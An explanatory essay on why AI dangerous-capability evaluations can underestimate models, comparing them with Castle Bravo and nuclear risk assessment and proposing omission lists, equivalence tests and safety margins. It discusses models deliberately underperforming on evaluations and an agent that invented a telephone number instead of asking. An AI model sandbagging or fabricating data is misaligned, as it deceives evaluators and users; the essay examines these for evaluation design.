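Ord and colleagues also give an example in which no disaster occurred. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists considered whether it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet. One influential paper put the probability below two in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap. The safety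 case had relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but people can only observe a planet that has survived. Correcting for this lowered the estimated risk to less than one in a trillion per year, so experts had been right that the risk was very low, even though they had relied on a flawed argument for years.

### Who has compared AI with Castle Bravo

Ord and colleagues used Castle Bravo as their main example of a model failure. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), about whether a court should stop a particle collider, repeated the example and added that the Romeo test had exceeded its predicted yield for the same reason. Three later works connect Castle Bravo with AI.

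Ord (2022) wrote *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* for people developing AI and other transformative technologies. He uses Bravo to question how much anyone should have trusted the wartime calculation that the atmosphere would not ignite. He thinks the chance of a major error should be below 1% for a risk of that size, yet scientists with more time and knowledge later made such an error in a similar calculation for Bravo. He also warns that the bomb project and the development of AI differ in major ways.

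Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, coins the phrase "the Castle Bravo problem" for dangerous capabilities that are latent in nature and that people understand too late. He mainly worries that superintelligent AI will discover new technologies of this kind, but one of his examples is close to the assumption of inertness. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect humans and other eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) out of its training data, and the model then performed very badly when asked to generate human viruses. Because the model's weights are public, anyone can try to undo this by fine-tuning. Nielsen thinks that would almost certainly work, and the developers warned that it might.

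*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts Bravo with Fermi's reactor. Fermi's experiment had few visible safety measures, and the supplement attributes its success to his understanding of chain reactions. It concedes that he could have been wrong, as the designers of Bravo were about lithium-7, and argues that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well as Fermi could model his reactor. Fermi's understanding also had limits. He ran his reactor at very low power, which could not have revealed xenon's effect on the reaction.

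All these works attribute Bravo's extra yield to lithium-7, but Bates and Chadwick's calculations contradict this. The yield prediction was still wrong, so Bravo still supports the general point that experts are fallible. The fallout forecast, which left out the top of the mushroom cloud, is a better example of a component wrongly treated as inert. Ord and colleagues also classify Kelvin's error as a failure of theory, on the grounds that nobody knew about radioactivity. But the omission that mattered was convection, which Kelvin knew about, so his error was also a failure of the model.

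### Components that arrive after the test

One could object that the two errors are different in kind. Bravo's designers misjudged the device they were testing, which already contained the lithium-7. The AI evaluator may have measured the tested configuration perfectly, and someone else later built a different one using a scaffold published after the test.

That defends the score but not the developer's decision to release the model. Releasing a model means predicting what people will do with it, and those people will have the June scaffold. The evaluator's mistake is also harder to discover than the bomb designers' was, because an AI test can't show the effect of a component that is absent. A full-scale bomb test included everything in the bomb, so it exposed the error within seconds.

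In other ways evaluators are better off than the physicists. A scaffold does nothing until someone connects it to the model, and a developer that runs the model on its own servers can watch for this and restrict access. Evaluators can also name most of what they leave out, such as token budgets and web access, even if they don't know how much either would add. The claim that AI systems have "at least as many" poorly understood components is therefore hard to defend, and nobody has a sensible way to count them. But the argument only requires that a few such components could change the decision.

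The stronger half of the claim is that the components change. Once physicists had measured how lithium-7 reacts with fast neutrons, the measurements applied to every later bomb. An evaluator who measures the effect of a larger token budget on one model learns much less about the next model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a statement by an international group of researchers, reports that people often discover unexpected capabilities only after deployment, and that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability.

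### Repeating the test before release

An evaluator can rerun an AI test overnight with a different scaffold, whereas the United States could hardly have repeated the Bravo test a dozen times to see how the yield varied. This is an advantage, but the most informative AI tests can be expensive. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) recommend giving agents a few long, realistic tasks and letting people help with incidental obstacles. They had an agent build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. This cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on developing the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had approved it. A more demanding experiment, in which Anthropic's agents wrote a C compiler (a program that translates code for a computer to run), cost about $20,000. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that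 repeating such experiments hundreds of times isn't feasible, but add that finding the best an agent can do takes fewer runs than measuring its average.

Repeating an evaluation also helps only if something changes between runs. A hundred runs without a debugger narrow the error bars around a result that may be misleading. Ord and colleagues argue more generally that a second argument reduces the chance of error to the extent that it is independent of the first. Suppose two evaluations each have a 10% chance of being unsound, and one sound evaluation is enough. If their errors are independent, both are unsound 1% of the time, and the total in the earlier example falls from 3.9% to about 1.3%, but it stays at 3.9% if both rely on the same mistaken assumption.

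The advantage ends once the developer publishes the weights and can no longer act on a bad result. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore argues that developers who will have no control after release owe the most thorough elicitation before it. It generally criticises policies that focus on restricting access to models, but admits that the elicitation gap is the best argument for them, because a developer that can't tell what others will get out of a model has good reason to limit who can use it.

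### Errors in the other direction

The Koon nuclear test produced a tenth of its predicted yield, and AI tests can also overstate danger. Kapoor and colleagues explain that if a task is precise enough for a benchmark, developers can also train on it, so a model can score well without having the broader skill. The same benchmark can understate ability if the agent fails because of a website's rate limit. For chemical and biological weapons, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds it unclear whether evaluations underestimate or overestimate the risk, partly because they usually test one tool at a time, while a real project might combine several. Since the errors can go in either direction, it is not clear why doubt about a test should make us more worried.

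Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument need not raise the estimate of risk. Doubt pulls any extreme estimate towards what we would otherwise believe. If an evaluation puts the chance of a dangerous capability at 90%, and we would otherwise put it at 30%, a 10% chance that the evaluation is unsound lowers the total to 84%. Doubt raises the estimate in the main example only because 1% is so low. The argument is therefore a reason to distrust reassuring results, but not to assume that every score is too low.

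Another objection is that the argument would rule out releasing any model, since no evaluation is certain to be sound. Ord and colleagues consider a version of this about dropping a pencil, which nobody can prove won't destroy the world. They reply that with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the risks cancel out. This reply doesn't carry over to an AI model that can break into computers, because it does have a plausible mechanism for harm. A better reply is that the formula gives a probability, so the developer can still release the model if the capability would be unlikely even without the evaluation, or if the burden of the safeguards would outweigh the expected harm.

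### Whether evaluations can set an upper bound

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reaches a stronger conclusion without drawing on physics. It argues that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds, and that more thorough testing of the current kind can't fix this, because evaluators have no principled way to know whether their elicitation was good enough. When a model fails a task, it is always possible that it would succeed with more training or a new scaffold.

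Their main example is a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. They add that a model can learn from what it reads during a task. A model that is slightly too weak at each of several skills an attack requires may look safe, yet a few examples in the prompt could improve all of those skills at once.

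The Naptime result shows that the first evaluation was a poor upper bound, but it doesn't show that every evaluation must be. After a good scaffold had raised the score by 66 points to 71%, the next one could add at most 29 more. An evaluator can't prove that no configuration will ever succeed, but a release decision seldom requires such proof.

Barnett and Thiergart partly accept this for misuse. They argue, as does Redwood Research, that evaluators only have to outdo the attackers. Evaluators can do this if they can fine-tune the model or use a version without safety training, as long as nobody steals the weights. Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations fall well short of this standard, and doubt that evaluators could match a determined state. The approach also fails when the weights are published, because attackers then have the same access as evaluators.

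In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) answers the broader complaint that a clean result tells us little. How much it tells us depends on how common the suspected harm is. Suppose a model produces harmful answers to either 1% or 0.5% of prompts. If 138 prompts in a row produce none, the odds of the higher rate halve, and after 458 they fall to a tenth of their starting value. But if the possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run of 520 prompts lowers the odds of the higher one by only 23%. If the higher rate is below about one in 70,000 and the lower is half of it, even 100,000 clean prompts can't halve the odds of the higher one.

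A skilled attempt to elicit the behaviour can provide as much evidence as thousands of prompts. If a procedure finds a problem 90% of the time when the model has it, and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when it doesn't, one clean result divides the odds that the model has the problem by nine, lowering an evaluator's estimate from 30% to 4.5%. But if a missing tool meant the procedure would find the problem only 30% of the time, the same result should lower the estimate only to 25%. In Kaur's formula, a mistaken assumption of inertness appears as an overestimate of how well the procedure works. The mistake also affects every trial, so 458 prompts run through the same faulty set-up are much weaker evidence than 458 independent ones.

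Kaur agrees with Barnett and Thiergart on one point, that a clean benchmark result is almost no evidence that a model is incapable under every form of elicitation. The two positions are compatible because a clean result can provide considerable evidence about a stated procedure and adversary.

Harm by an AI system acting on its own is a harder case. The evaluators then have no human attacker to outperform, and Barnett and Thiergart argue that the system might use abilities no human knew how to elicit, or underperform on purpose. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) formalizes the worry about deliberate underperformance: a model that can draw every distinction its evaluator draws can behave exactly like a model that lacks the ability being tested. Trying harder to elicit the ability then doesn't help, though a more perceptive evaluator might.

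Fine-tuning can bring out some hidden skills, but Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can write training examples of a skill beyond human ability. Reinforcement learning partly meets this objection, because it needs no such examples and a working attack on a computer is easy to recognise. But it can still fail to bring out a skill that the model almost never shows, as it did with the password-locked models in mathematics.

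Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify the assumptions behind each evaluation. Outside experts would review them, and regulators would halt high-risk development if the justifications were inadequate. Barnett and Thiergart also think it is unclear how anyone could currently justify assuming full elicitation for autonomous systems. A regulator who accepted both views would have to halt any high-risk project whose safety case relied on that assumption, however well its model did in the tests.

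## How to test the assumption and allow for its failure

Evaluators can't test every configuration, but they can test the omissions most likely to matter and keep a safety margin for the rest. The first step is to list what the test leaves out. Nuclear regulators face a similar problem, and their rules are a useful model for this step.

### Listing the omissions

A company that wants to change how it runs a nuclear plant can support its request with a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which estimates how often accidents would damage the reactor core. No PRA covers everything. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) calls the resulting doubt "completeness uncertainty". This manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission distinguishes omissions that analysts know about from those they have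 not recognised. Analysts must justify the known omissions, and the regulator relies on protections such as safety margins for the rest.

Analysts justify a known omission by screening it. They first look for a simple argument that it can't matter, as with avalanches at a plant in the desert. If there is none, they estimate its effect using cautious assumptions. The most cautious estimate, a bounding analysis, assumes the worst credible outcome, for example that any fire in a room destroys all the equipment there. If the risk is still negligible, the analysts can leave the item out, but they have to document why.

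AI evaluators can use bounding analyses too. OpenAI in effect did this when it counted all of GPT-6 Astra's refusals on a biology test as correct answers. Similarly, an evaluator who can't allow web access could paste in the most useful documents an attacker might find.

An analysis that looks cautious may still miss the worst case. Drouin and colleagues give the example of a study of pipe breaks between 8 and 24 inches across. It would not be bounding, because a smaller or larger break could have worse effects. An evaluator who gives a model a very large token budget but no debugger could miss the worst case in the same way.

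The manual also limits how much analysts can leave out in total. Each accident sequence they drop should contribute less than 1% of the estimated core damage frequency from that hazard, and all the dropped sequences together less than 5%. Without the second limit, analysts could divide a serious risk into 20 parts of 0.9% each and drop all of them, omitting 18% of the total. AI evaluators also need a limit on the combined effect of their omissions, but these percentages don't carry over. The frequencies of separate accidents add up, whereas AI components can interact, as the tool and the longer budget did in the earlier example.

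For an AI evaluation, the list might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Component | Setting in the test | Recorded reason for not going further | When to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | None | The weights are private and customers can't fine-tune the model | Someone steals the weights, or the developer offers fine-tuning |
| Web access | Off | Evaluators supplied the relevant manuals instead | The model fails for lack of a fact that is online |
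| Token budget | 50 million | The score stopped rising at 20 million | The developer updates the model |
| Scaffold | One of two tried | The other raised the score by less than the agreed limit | Someone publishes a better scaffold |
| Human help | None | No money for a trial | Immediately, if the result is close to the threshold |

The last entry doesn't show that human help is inert. It records that nobody knows, so the safety margin has to cover it.

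A complete list is harder to make for AI than for a reactor. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that a model's capabilities depend on prompting, connected tools and the systems others build around it. It adds that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their models. It helps to start with the attacker. AISI suggests asking how well each type can apply elicitation techniques, how much they know about the subject, and how much computation they can afford.

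Not every entry needs the same amount of work. The nuclear regulator expects stronger justification as the estimated risk approaches the limit. Likewise, a short explanation may be enough for a model that scores 5% against a threshold of 50%, but not for one that scores 45%. Drouin and colleagues also expect analysts to walk through the plant, where possible, to check their reasons for omitting something. Evaluators can do the equivalent by reading transcripts and confirming that each tool runs on the test machine.

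### Varying components singly and in combination

AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments calls for a suitable baseline and a pilot study. The pilot can reveal a broken tool or a misleading instruction before the evaluator starts hundreds of runs. The evaluator can then change one component at a time, which requires relatively few runs but misses interactions between components.

A full factorial design tests every combination. If each component has two settings, that means

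2^*n* configurations.

Suppose the test has 45 tasks, the model attempts each one twice, and an attempt costs $10. One configuration then costs $900. Testing every combination of five components takes 32 configurations and costs $28,800, while ten components take 1,024 and cost $921,600. But every run provides information about every component. With five components, for instance, the evaluator can compare the 16 configurations that have a debugger with the 16 that don't.

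Fractional designs cost less because they test only some of the combinations, but they can't separate every possible effect. With a tool, a longer budget and a new scaffold, the evaluator could test each alone and then all three together, which is four of the eight combinations. If each change alone scores about 10% and all three together score 40%, combining them matters, but the evaluator can't tell whether two of them would be enough. For ten components, a standard design with 128 configurations costs $115,200 and separates all the individual effects and all the interactions between pairs. It assumes that interactions among three or more components are negligible, which is another assumption of inertness.

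A safety evaluator can often start by giving the model every useful component at once. If the model still scores far below the threshold, the main remaining worry about those components is that some of them lowered its score, as planning first did for Claude Haiku 4.5. Removing them one at a time takes another ten configurations and will reveal any single component that had this effect.

Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on disclosing the harness, accept two ways of comparing models. Evaluators can run every model in one specified harness, or they can vary both and divide the variation in scores into three parts:

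total variance = variance from models + variance from harnesses + variance from their interaction.

A ranking of models tested in one harness holds only for that harness. The second method shows how often the ranking changes, but the variances aren't enough to decide whether to release a model. If a model scores 10% in four harnesses and 60% in a fifth, an attacker will use the fifth. The evaluator should therefore publish the result for every combination, including the highest.

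### Showing that a component is inert

A finding of "no significant difference" doesn't show that a component is inert, because a small test can miss a large effect. The evaluator has to rule out any effect large enough to matter, using an equivalence test. The evaluator first chooses a limit, such as 5 percentage points, then runs the test and calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies between −5 and +5, the evaluator can treat the component as inert at that limit. The chance of wrongly passing a component whose true effect is 5 points or more is then at most about 5%. When the only worry is added capability, only the upper end of the interval has to be below the limit.

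Liu and Han used this method on their larger set of software-repair tasks. Four of their comparisons show why significance and equivalence are different questions:

| Model | Scaffolds compared | Difference in points | 90% interval | Includes zero? | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Code minus OpenCode | −0.2 | −1.8 to 1.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code minus mini-SWE-agent | 2.0 | 0.4 to 3.9 | No | Yes |
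| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Claude Code minus OpenCode | 2.9 | −0.3 to 6.1 | Yes | No |
| Qwen3.8-27B | mini-SWE-agent minus OpenCode | 9.2 | 6.1 to 12.3 | No | No |

With Qwen3.6, the difference could be as large as 6 points, but the interval includes zero, so an evaluator might report no significant difference and call the choice of scaffold inert. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code may have a small advantage, but the data rule out an advantage as large as 5 points. With Qwen3.8, even the low end of the interval is above the limit.

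The evaluator also needs to know how much scores change when nothing does, and the simplest way to find out is to run the same configuration again. On Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks, two identical runs typically disagreed on 13% of tasks. If a component has no effect, the standard error of the difference between one run with it and one run without it is then about

√(0.13 / 45) ≈ 5.4 percentage points,

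and the 90% interval extends 1.645 × 5.4 ≈ 8.8 points on each side. Even if the two scores were identical, the interval would run from about −9 to +9, so a single pair of runs on 45 tasks can't show that anything is inert at a limit of 5 points. By Liu and Han's estimate, it would also miss a real difference of a dozen or so points about half the time.

With 450 tasks and the same rate of disagreement, the standard error falls to 1.7 points, and a component that has no effect would pass about 80% of the time. Few dangerous capability evaluations have that many tasks, but running the 45 tasks ten times in each of the two configurations gives the same precision. That takes 900 attempts, or $9,000 at $10 each. However, repeating the same tasks only supports a conclusion about those 45.

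The limit should depend on how far the model scores below the threshold. If it scores 30% and the threshold is 50%, a limit of 5 points seems safe for one component. But ten components that each pass at that limit could together add nearly 50 points, even without interacting. Dividing the 20-point gap equally among the ten would give each a limit of 2 points. Because precision improves with the square root of the number of attempts, this smaller limit takes (5 / 2)² = 6.25 times as many attempts, or 5,625 per component. Adding all ten components at once and testing their combined effect may take fewer attempts.

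The evaluator also has to set the limit before seeing the results. Otherwise, it is too easy to see that the interval ends at 6.8 points and then decide that 7 is acceptable.

### Capability curves

A single score hides how much more a model could do with more resources. In this invented example, two models have the same score at the budget an evaluator happened to choose:

| Budget per task | Model A | Model B |
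|---|---|---|
| $1 | 18% | 5% |
| $10 | 20% | 20% |
| $100 | 21% | 38% |

Plotting success against budget gives a capability curve. If the threshold is 30%, Model B crosses it somewhere between $10 and $100. Its score is still rising at the largest budget tested, so $100 may be too little to find its limit.

For this reason, Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting results by cost, for example as the success rate for a given amount of money or the chance of at least one success in many attempts. Evaluators can draw similar curves for the number of hints or the amount of expert help. Each curve covers only the configuration the evaluator tested, so Model A's flat scores might still rise if it had a debugger.

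### Helping an agent past incidental obstacles

In a small study, a person can step in when an agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the capability under test, such as a CAPTCHA. Kapoor and colleagues allowed this in their iPhone app experiment. They spent about eight hours setting up the accounts and equipment, and did two dry runs to find faults. The agent then wrote a simple breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes. People intervened five times. Four interventions were for a software crash or for steps that Apple's rules required a person to take. The fifth was the agent's own fault, because it forgot where to find the login details. If every intervention had counted as a failure, the test would not have shown that the agent could do nearly all the work.

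Evaluators should record each intervention and the reason for it, or readers may credit the agent with something a person did. How much this distinction matters also depends on the threshold being tested. Human help would have defeated the purpose of OpenAI's expert-led tests of Astra, but if the concern is a criminal working with a model, the test can realistically include a person who restarts a crashed program or solves a login puzzle.

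One success in such a study shows that the agent can do the task under favourable conditions, but not how reliably. A failure shows little unless someone identifies the obstacle from the transcript, removes it, and sees the agent fail again. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that so few runs aren't enough to rank models.

The transcripts can also reveal other problems. When Apple's form asked for a telephone number, the agent made one up instead of asking for one. The researchers had told it that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to invent the number.

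### Testing again after release

A reason for leaving something out can stop being valid. Drouin and colleagues give the example of a plant that leaves tornadoes out of its risk assessment because barriers protect it from flying debris. If workers temporarily move a barrier, the reason no longer holds, even though tornadoes are no more common. Analysts therefore have to review their omissions whenever the plant changes.

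The last column of an evaluator's list serves the same purpose. A new public scaffold or a sharp fall in prices should trigger another test, even if the model hasn't changed. Rerunning only the tasks that the model nearly completed would often be enough to show whether the change matters, and a full evaluation could follow if it does.

Developers can also monitor customers' requests and the model's responses. Davidson and colleagues suggest that this could reduce the need for both exhaustive elicitation and a large safety margin, because when a dangerous enhancement appears, the developer could block it or limit access to the model. This works only if the developer still controls the model and notices the enhancement in time.

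### Choosing a safety margin

A safety margin can cover components that nobody has thought of, as DuPont's spare fuel channels did at Hanford. Davidson and colleagues recommend treating measured capabilities as a lower bound and starting protective measures before they reach the level considered dangerous. If that level is a 50% success rate and the margin is 15 points, the developer adds safeguards at 35%.

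Making the test easier to pass also builds in a margin, because a model then reaches the threshold sooner. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and the evaluation threshold as met if the model passed at least half the tasks. A low pass mark requires more attempts. If a model succeeds 10% of the time, evaluators need 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

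The size of the margin could come from past elicitation gaps. Suppose evaluators have recorded how far later elicitation raised the scores of *n* earlier models. If the next model is no different in kind from those, the chance that its gap will exceed all the earlier ones is

1 / (*n* + 1).

If the next gap came from the same distribution as 19 past gaps, a margin as large as the biggest of them would be too small about 5% of the time. But models do change in kind, and published gaps are a biased sample. Published gaps also vary widely, from 8 points in METR's GPT-4 experiment to 36 for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench.

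Davidson and colleagues' survey offers another rough guide, since most of its techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation and some more than a twentyfold one. If a tenfold increase adds 20 points on a particular test, then a fivefold increase adds

20 × log₁₀(5) ≈ 14 points,

and a twentyfold increase adds about 26. With a threshold of 50%, the developer would act at 36% or 24%. Several techniques together could add more, though Davidson and colleagues suspect that the benefits diminish as they accumulate.

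A large enough margin makes every model fail. With a margin of 36 points and a threshold of 30%, even a model that never succeeded would count as dangerous, so the developer would learn nothing from the evaluation. Drouin and colleagues describe a related problem in nuclear analysis, where very cautious estimates of minor risks can hide which risks are important.

A margin should shrink as evaluators test more of the components it was meant to cover, so one fixed margin doesn't suit every evaluation. If evaluators have already tried the best scaffolds and a large token budget, they don't need to allow 36 points for a better scaffold. A shrinking margin also rewards developers for testing thoroughly. Evaluators should still keep some margin for components that aren't on the list.

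If a model still fails with a reasonable margin, the developer can apply the safeguards, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4 Thinking without being certain that the model had the capability. Nuclear operators can also restrict a proposed change to what the analysis covered. An AI developer could likewise release a model without fine-tuning or web access until it has tested the model with them, although users may be able to connect the model to the web themselves.

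### What laws and company policies require

The European Union has the most specific rules on elicitation. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers general-purpose AI, and its safety chapter applies to models that could pose large-scale risks. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Commission released the code on July 10, 2025 as a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for these models took effect on August 2, 2025, and enforcement starts on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

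Appendix 3.2 requires companies that sign the code to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. These methods must "minimize under-elicitation and model deception during model evaluation" and "match both the capabilities of potential misuse actors and the model's expected use context". The summary gives examples of what evaluators might adapt, including computation at the time of use, rate limits, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompts. This list includes many of the components that evaluators have wrongly assumed to be inert.

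The "state of the art" standard rises as methods improve, but if no company tests a component, leaving it out may still meet the standard. The European Commission's text also allows a less advanced method if it can "conclusively" rule out the risk. That is sensible for a weak model far below a threshold. For a stronger model, the developer would have to justify the assumption of inertness by showing that better elicitation wouldn't change the result.

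Anthropic's policy has changed several times. The first version, from 2023, had the numerical pass marks that Davidson and colleagues cite. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, it also committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. A 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The policy put no number on this safety margin, so outsiders can't easily check whether a model meets it.

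Anthropic substantially rewrote its scaling policy on February 24, 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, has sections on a safety roadmap, published risk reports and external review of those reports. External reviewers could be a useful check on assumptions of inertness if they can see the full list of components and ask for further tests.

OpenAI also doesn't publish how much margin it leaves for the better elicitation that it warns about in its system cards, so readers can't tell whether the warning affects its decisions.

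In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median was 17% on risk analysis and evaluation, the part that covers thresholds. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored only 39% on that part. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks.

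These scores measure what companies had promised in writing, which may differ from what they do. Anthropic has since replaced its policy, which had scored highest. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation, and that phrases such as "as appropriate" make it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

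Vague wording may also have a legal advantage. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of them. A company that promises to stay "sufficiently far away" from a threshold is much harder to fine than one that promises a 15-point margin, because a breach of the numerical promise would be plain.
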